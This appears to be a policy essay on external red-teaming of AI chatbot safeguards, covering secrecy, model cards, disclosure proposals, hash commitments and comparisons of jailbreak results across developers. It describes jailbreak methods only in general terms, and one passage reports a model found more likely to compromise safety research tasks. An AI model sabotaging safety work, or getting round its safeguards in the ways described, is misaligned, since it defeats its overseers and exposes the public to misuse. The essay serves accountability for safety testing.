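In May 2026, the New York Times agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot that UK AISI's red team got to answer questions about anthrax. The name would have made the attack easier to copy by telling attackers which of several products to try. But without it, readers can't tell whether they use the product, and its developer faces no public pressure to fix it. The case for secrecy weakens once the developer has fixed the weakness, so the institute and the newspaper could have agreed on a later date for naming the system. The article doesn't mention such a date or say whether the company had fixed this particular weakness.

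Testers also hide their methods to prevent manipulation, as techUK reported UK AISI does. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the test questions, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the test or judging how difficult the requests were. Secrecy makes less sense when the developer supplied the requests, as OpenAI did for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5.

Trade secret claims are harder for readers to assess, because a company can call nearly any detail of its system commercially valuable. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because the results depended on internal test frameworks, very large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic does not sell. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI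 and Google, and thought Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compare with competitors'. With safeguards, too, readers rarely learn enough about a repair to tell whether it fixed the cause.

Testers may also withhold embarrassing results to keep their access. Suppose ten teams each attack a product for a week, and each has an even chance of finding a universal jailbreak. On average, five will succeed. If those five don't publish and the others do, readers will see only the five unsuccessful attacks.

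National security is the strongest reason for secrecy and the hardest for outsiders to question. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run tests related to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* says the institute cannot publish the full scope of its methods, and it leaves out the details of the institute's work on dual-use science altogether. That work presumably covers chemical and biological weapons, so the public knows least about government testing in the area that companies defend most heavily. The New York Times reports that the institute shares much of its private research with certain government agencies and companies.

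Governments and companies can publish test results without revealing the secret material behind them. Anthropic published the detection rate of its nuclear classifier without revealing the NNSA's indicators. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* includes the rise in the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a figure that would not help anyone find one.

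### Reading a line such as "tested by UK AISI"

A line about external testing in a model's card may not refer to a safeguard test. In its card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic mentions external testing by UK AISI, but that tested how well the model could attack simulated networks. Anthropic also says there that Opus 5's safeguards match Fable 5's, except for one change to what they permit. A safeguard result for Fable 5 would therefore be good but incomplete evidence about Opus 5.

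If it was a safeguard test, these questions cover most of what a reader needs:

1. Which version did the testers attack, and which safeguards were on?
2. What could they see or switch off that an ordinary user couldn't?
3. How many hours did they spend, including dead ends?
4. Who wrote the prohibited requests, and how many were there?
5. How many bypasses did the testers find, and how many of those were universal?
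6. How many did the developer fix, and did it fix the cause or only block the examples?
7. Did the same testers then attack the launch configuration?
8. Who wrote the sentence, and could the testers object to it?

A developer could answer all eight in a paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> Between 3 and 14 May, four UK AISI testers spent 160 hours attacking a release candidate with all safeguards on and account bans off. They could see classifier labels. They found three universal jailbreaks using 40 requests they had written. We fixed the cause of two and blocked the third. In a 30-hour retest of the launch configuration, they found one more, which we have not yet fixed. UK AISI has checked this paragraph.

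Nothing here explains how to carry out an attack. The developer might reasonably hold back the sentence about the unfixed jailbreak for a few weeks, since attackers would learn from it that the jailbreak exists. The developer could publish the rest on launch day.

In the summary of its card for Fable 5, Anthropic mentions internal and external red-teaming, then concludes that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The card's introduction says that results come from the final snapshots of the models unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, but that doesn't establish which classifiers were running around them. The summary doesn't cover the testers' access, hours or requests, how many bypasses they found, what Anthropic fixed or whether anyone retested.

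The card's section on robustness testing is worth reading after the summary. It has separate headings for UK AISI, the bug bounty and other outside testers. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in the full card the jailbreak that UK AISI extended to longer agent tasks within days. "Extremely difficult" may still be fair for an attacker without the institute's skills or access, but few people who read only the summary would guess that a government team had made that much progress so quickly.

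Anthropic's claim about thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak combines the work of two governments and several private organisations, so it doesn't show how long any one team worked or what that team could see. Five teams that each spend 400 hours repeating the same early steps will probably find less than one team that spends 2,000 hours building on its own results.

Simula found more bad news deep in the same card. UK AISI's tests of the model's behaviour, rather than its safeguards, found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's summary describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. Simula thought Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed, and saw comparable faults in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. The card is more than 300 pages long, so most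 readers can miss an outside tester's finding even when it is published.

Some model cards disclose much less. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports in a short paragraph that outside evaluators tested an early version of the model, including the limits of what it refuses, but it doesn't name the evaluators or give their hours or findings. Because they tested an early version, the paragraph is weak evidence about the product on sale. The card then reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. That result comes from xAI's own tests, though a hurried reader might credit it to the outside evaluators.

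### Publishing more without publishing the attack

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers, and all 12 got zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Scores for openness about evaluation results in general were higher. Anthropic did best with 77%, while OpenAI and Microsoft each got 64%.

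The most detailed proposal comes from Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It concerns evaluators who work inside a company and examine how the company uses its own AI, but its publication terms would suit safeguard tests too. It describes four levels of disclosure:

| What the public gets | Advantage | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Companies are most willing to take part | Nobody outside can judge the work or press for repairs |
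| A statement that a review took place, with its purpose and dates | Reviews don't happen entirely in secret | Readers may mistake taking part for passing |
| A summary of scope, access, findings and recommendations | Readers learn the result and its limits | They can't check the evidence, and the parties may leave out near misses |
| A detailed report with methods and evidence | Readers can judge the reasoning for themselves | It takes longer to prepare and may expose weaknesses |

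Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would have the final say over the text and would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and explain why it declined the others.

Stricter terms may discourage companies from taking part, which matters when testing is voluntary. One compromise is an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but still requires disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. The clause could let developers hide the reports that readers most need. However, if companies normally published good results, readers would start to treat a bare statement that a review had happened as bad news, and using the clause could harm the developer nearly as much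 as publishing the findings. This would work only if the public knew that the company had used the clause, because otherwise a bare statement might just mean that the report was late.

Evaluators may be unable to publish all the evidence behind their findings, even when they control what they write. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a report on their internal use of AI, and did not require METR to get their approval before publishing. The report still omits some supporting context and does not mark every omission. When METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. The investigators did describe the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions.

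How much is published depends largely on how the agreement defines sensitive information. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that developers could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to somebody else, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This would give developers far less control than a right to approve the whole text. "Commercially sensitive" is the difficult category, because a report that testers broke a product's safeguards in six hours could cost the company sales. A safer agreement would list facts that are never sensitive, such as the hours spent and the number of bypasses found. OpenAI's recommendations for outside reports have the same weakness, because they make an exception for "any security or confidentiality concerns" and OpenAI's contracts define confidential information very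 broadly.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a general reporting template for AI evaluations. To help identify missing results, the template includes questions about whether anyone tested earlier versions without reporting the results, whether the reported version differs from the released one, and which audiences received the findings at each stage. Answers to the last question would be informative for UK AISI, whose findings may reach a developer and several governments long before the public. But the template relies on honest answers, and a developer that had withheld a bad result could leave the relevant question unanswered.

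The same template suggests cryptographic commitments for material that has to stay secret. These rely on a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash. Before a test, UK AISI could put its requests, scoring rubrics and definition of a universal jailbreak into a file and publish only the hash. Later, an auditor with the right clearance could recalculate the hash from the file and confirm that nobody had swapped the requests or loosened the definition after seeing the results. The institute could do the same with its full findings on the day it sends them to the developer.

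This would be especially useful where the developer keeps no record of the test. Anthropic said in 2025 that external evaluations of its models ran with settings that prevented the company from storing the content. The settings protect the testers' questions, but they may leave the testers' files as the only complete record.

A hash shows only that a file has not changed, so someone both sides trust still has to read the requests and judge whether they were any good. A hash also can't reveal a test that nobody registered. If a company commissions five tests and the testers publish hashes for only the two that went well, the record will look perfect. Registering every test when it starts would fix this, but developers would have to accept that the public could see each test begin and ask what became of it.

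Some details will have to stay secret even after a developer fixes a flaw. If similar jailbreaks probably remain, as UK AISI believed of GPT-5.6, publishing the fixed ones could help someone find the others. For such cases, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving a government body a largely unredacted report when a concern is serious and the company's own governance has failed to resolve it. UK AISI has the full findings of its own tests but cannot make a company act on them. A parliamentary committee could hear those findings in private and say publicly whether the developer's account was fair. Its members would need clearance and some technical help, and the companies would have to trust them not to leak.

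## What outside testing adds to a company's own

A developer can start attacking its own safeguards earlier than any outsider, keep going for longer and spend far more. It also sees every log and doesn't have to negotiate access. Outside testing is therefore worthwhile only if outsiders find things the developer would have missed, know things it doesn't, or reach judgements that people have more reason to trust.

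### GPT-5.6 from inside and outside

GPT-5.6 is a good model for comparing a company's own testing with outside testing, because OpenAI described both its own attacks on the safeguards and those of outsiders. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used some programs that repeatedly adjusted a prompt to improve its results, some that learned to attack through trial and reward, and some that tried many candidate attacks on the task at hand. The search took 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single A100 chip.

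The best jailbreak from this search barely reduced the model's hacking ability. The model solved 83.0% of tasks with it and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first, and on 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

Few outside teams have the resources for a search on this scale. But the 0% applies to one attack, which OpenAI had already studied when it made the repairs, so it is little evidence of how well the repairs work against attacks that OpenAI's programs never produced.

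UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. This suggests that, after all OpenAI's internal work, a well-informed outside team still expected to find more. It doesn't quite show that a few people outperformed OpenAI's 80 years of computing. OpenAI doesn't give the order of events, so UK AISI may have attacked some versions before OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI also doesn't say whether its programs had already found any of the same jailbreaks, and UK AISI could see the classifier labels and policy wording.

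FAR.AI got a more reassuring result for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published three weeks after the model's launch, describes how FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four companies' models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker using its toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

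At an assumed $150 an hour, $14,000 would buy about 93 hours of a specialist's time, much more than UK AISI often needed. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known techniques, while UK AISI's experts could adapt to what they saw inside the system. FAR.AI also says that people with jailbreaking expertise could probably find far more ways past the safeguards than its headline figures suggest. A company that hired only one of these teams would have got a very different impression of its safeguards than if it had hired the other.

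Developers also have evidence that outsiders can't easily get, especially their customers' conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that the rate of prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the rate of prohibited mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.2. The method is good for predicting ordinary use but less informative about determined attackers, who will change their behaviour when a new model refuses them.

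### Did outsiders find what insiders had missed?

OpenAI says that outside analysis helps it spot issues it "might otherwise miss". The clearest example is CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI had already tested and released the version that CAISI broke. UK AISI's discovery of configuration faults is also persuasive, because people who have built a classifier will naturally test it and may not notice that some material never reaches it.

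Still, insiders might also have found the faults that outsiders found. OpenAI's staff, for example, might have found the same jailbreaks with another two weeks of work. To find out, a company would need to have equally skilled inside and outside teams attack the same version with the same access and hours. The companies' accounts of their work with the two institutes include no such comparison.

The tests of GPT-5 come closest. In a September 2025 post, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns as part of its "internal and external" work on biological safeguards. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI had given a similar total for outside testers and experts, but on a wider range of subjects. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the hours came from OpenAI's own staff.

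If the three campaigns were those by contracted biologists, FAR.AI and Gray Swan's arena, the first two together took only 460 hours. The arena's participants must then have spent about 4,500 hours, or roughly ten minutes on each of their 28,367 attempts, which is plausible. None of the three groups produced a confirmed bypass of every layer that still gave useful answers. UK AISI found an attack that evaded every layer, but its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and had bans switched off. Hours therefore explain little of the difference in results. Skill and access probably explain most of it, but nobody varied one while holding the other constant.

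A developer could estimate how many kinds of jailbreak neither team has found, with little extra work, by comparing the two lists of findings. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose an internal team finds 20 kinds of jailbreak and an outside team independently finds 10, of which 5 are on both lists. The outside team found a quarter of the internal team's 20, so its 10 are probably about a quarter of all the kinds that exist, which puts the total at about 40. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about 15 remain undiscovered. If 9 of the outside team's 10 had been on the internal team's list, the same calculation would leave only about one.

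The true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the estimate, because both teams are likely to find the easy ones first. Someone also has to decide when two jailbreaks are of the same kind. The method works only if the outsiders haven't seen the insiders' list. Anthropic gave government testers its records of known vulnerabilities in 2025, which was sensible for finding new faults but would spoil this estimate. A company could hold the list back for the first week.

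A company's own test can produce a more alarming result than an outside one. In a capability test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's experts supervised the model as it attacked a widely used browser, but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. Irregular, testing the same model from outside, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's test gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked without public internet access, so the outside result may partly reflect a more limited setup. An outside safeguard test could likewise find that the defences held partly because the testers had weaker tools than the developer.

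### What governments know that companies don't

OpenAI also credits governments with national security expertise. The best evidence that this expertise helps is Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which depended on the NNSA's knowledge of which questions are dangerous. Anthropic would have struggled to get that knowledge elsewhere.

The evidence is thinner for the two institutes. OpenAI mostly describes skills that a strong private firm could also have, such as using knowledge of a system's design to build attacks, automating the search for attacks, and combining software flaws with a technique for hijacking agents. Secret knowledge may well have shaped UK AISI's biological testing, but outsiders can't tell because the institute publishes its results without the details of its high-risk tasks.

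Governments also have the resources to study how much a successful bypass would help someone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group using only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean just over half of the AI group did.

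OpenAI's quizzes for contractors had found little or no benefit from ChatGPT agent. The institute's study used different tasks, so it doesn't contradict that result, but anyone who relied on the company's quizzes alone might underestimate the harm a bypass could do. A large company could run a similar study, so the outside testers' advantage here comes more from motivation than from secret knowledge.

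Governments also learn from outside testing. OpenAI says that working with leading models gives them the experience to develop technically sound best practices. That experience could benefit the public even when the developer learns nothing from a test.

### A judgement from someone who doesn't sell the product

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI called the model's safeguards "our most robust yet" and also reported that UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. Both statements can be true, but a customer who read only the first would have missed something important. The record therefore supports the claim that outside testers add a less flattering judgement.

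But OpenAI decided how to present that judgement. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra bases the claim of greater robustness partly on a single programme of internal and external jailbreak testing. Readers can't tell what the outside testers concluded on their own.

Outside testers have interests too. A private tester gains attention from a dramatic finding, and the British government wants AI companies to invest and to keep sharing their models. The government's press release for the *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards and linked safe AI to cleaner energy and national renewal, while the institute's own account was more measured.

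Nobody has published a fair test of whether outsiders judge bypasses differently from the company. Such a test would require both to rate the same bypasses before seeing each other's ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings, so the ratings would probably differ, but their account doesn't show who would be right more often.

### What only a tester of several companies can see

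An outsider can compare companies more credibly than a developer can. A developer could attack its rivals' public products, but few people would trust the results, and its rivals wouldn't show it their prototypes. By late 2025, the UK institute had studied the capabilities or safeguards of more than 30 leading systems and had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

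That unbroken record may have ended with Claude Fable 5, depending on whose definition of "universal" applies. Anthropic says that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the model before its release in June 2026, although UK AISI developed one that worked on long agent tasks.

The report's most quoted result is a fortyfold rise in the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute tested two anonymous systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first and just over seven hours for the second, or about 42 times as long. The institute doesn't say that the systems came from the same company, although the UK government's description of the result as an improvement "between model generations" makes it sound as if they did.

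The first test was quick because the team already knew a public attack that worked, but it had to invent one for the second. If nobody had published the first attack, the ratio between the two times might have been much smaller. But the testers presumably improved during those six months, so the seven hours may understate how much stronger the second system was. Davies, who leads the work, calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric".

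The rise in effort also seems to have been a single large step. If effort had kept growing fortyfold every six months, breaking a system released a year after the second would have taken more than 11,000 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. Cyber safeguards are a different defence, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the result is a reason not to extrapolate the trend.

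Differences between companies and subjects are as striking as the change over time:

| Comparison | Weaker | Stronger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |
| One model, biological misuse against other harms | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | Davies |
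| Four companies' models, cost of finding a universal jailbreak | $58 (Grok 4.5) | Over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain FAR.AI tested cost $58. An attack for cyber requests alone cost $24. Some of the components came from public forums, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes.

UK AISI also checked whether more capable models are harder to break. In a public attack competition it ran with Gray Swan, general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The effort a company put into its defences mattered much more. A single developer would struggle to establish this, because its newer models are usually both more capable and better safeguarded.

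Government testers get deeper access than FAR.AI needs for its leaderboard, but they disclose less about individual products. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name the systems it compares, so a hospital or bank choosing a model can't use it to avoid the weak one. FAR.AI names all four on its leaderboard. The institute might lose companies' cooperation if it named systems too, since they give it access voluntarily.

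The British government said the report would become a regular publication, but a second edition seems not to have appeared by October 2026, when AISI's home page still linked to a single report. Private groups have partly filled the gap. Gray Swan has launched a tracker that compares companies' models on 17 benchmarks, most of them about how AI agents behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. It develops benchmarks with Nvidia, but it still reported that an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to hidden instructions.

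Comparisons between companies matter because an attacker can choose the weakest product. If three companies make their models nearly unbreakable and a fourth, with a similar model, doesn't, the first three companies' work does little to stop attackers who are willing to switch. Open-weight models eventually have the same effect, since users can remove their safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Strong safeguards on the best closed models therefore give defenders some months to prepare, and perhaps fewer each year.

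### Objections

Outside teams are small. The British government says AISI's testing team is the largest of any state-backed AI body, but the institute covers many subjects besides safeguards. The results suggest that a few skilled people can find serious faults, sometimes in an afternoon. They can't cover every developer and retest after every repair and model change. A small team could cover more by checking the developer's work instead of repeating it, for instance by rerunning a random sample of 200 of the company's logged attacks on the launch configuration.

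The institutes also concentrate on a few severe harms. UK AISI reports that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biological misuse, and that even within a well-defended subject some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Companies' own tests cover many more of the ordinary harms. OpenAI's benchmarks for GPT-5.6 include self-harm, extremism and gore, and it reported that Sol scored 0.708 for avoiding disallowed gore, down from 0.800 for GPT-5.5. This division of work is reasonable because governments have more to contribute on weapons than on gore. But a good result on biological weapons is almost no evidence of how a chatbot will respond to a depressed teenager.

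Even well-connected testers depend on the developer's goodwill. Gleave has personal contacts at many developers, yet he and Barton-Cooper describe FAR.AI's experience of reporting jailbreaks as uneven. A leaderboard partly solves this, because companies can't avoid an unfavourable ranking by not inviting testers. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, a list of attacks that every leading model should withstand, based on defences that some developers already use. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which would give companies that want public contracts a commercial reason to fix their weaknesses. This approach works best for products already on sale, so it can't replace access to prototypes.

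Testers also can't stop a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 although UK AISI expected more jailbreaks. OpenAI's leaders used an internal report to help decide that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The public sees only a summary of that report, so outsiders can't check how it presented the testers' findings.

Giving testers a veto might make this worse, because a developer would hesitate to show an unfinished system to someone who could block it. There is a good case for keeping the people who look for faults separate from the people who approve releases. But that leaves approval to the developer unless a government takes it on, and in Britain and the United States no public body routinely approves a model's misuse safeguards before launch.

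Outside testing can reassure people more than it should. Someone who reads about a "40-fold improvement" may not notice that UK AISI broke the stronger system too. The institute also cautions that its measure shows whether a model complied with harmful requests, not whether a novice could have used the answers. Publishing how long testers worked, what access they had and what failed would help, but headlines will probably always leave out some of this.

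Without outside tests, the public would have to rely on the developers' own claims, which are also reassuring. False reassurance from an outside test would do the most damage if a developer cut back its own testing because a respected institute had looked at the model. That doesn't seem to have happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it tested the model's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release and gave its private testers more access than before.
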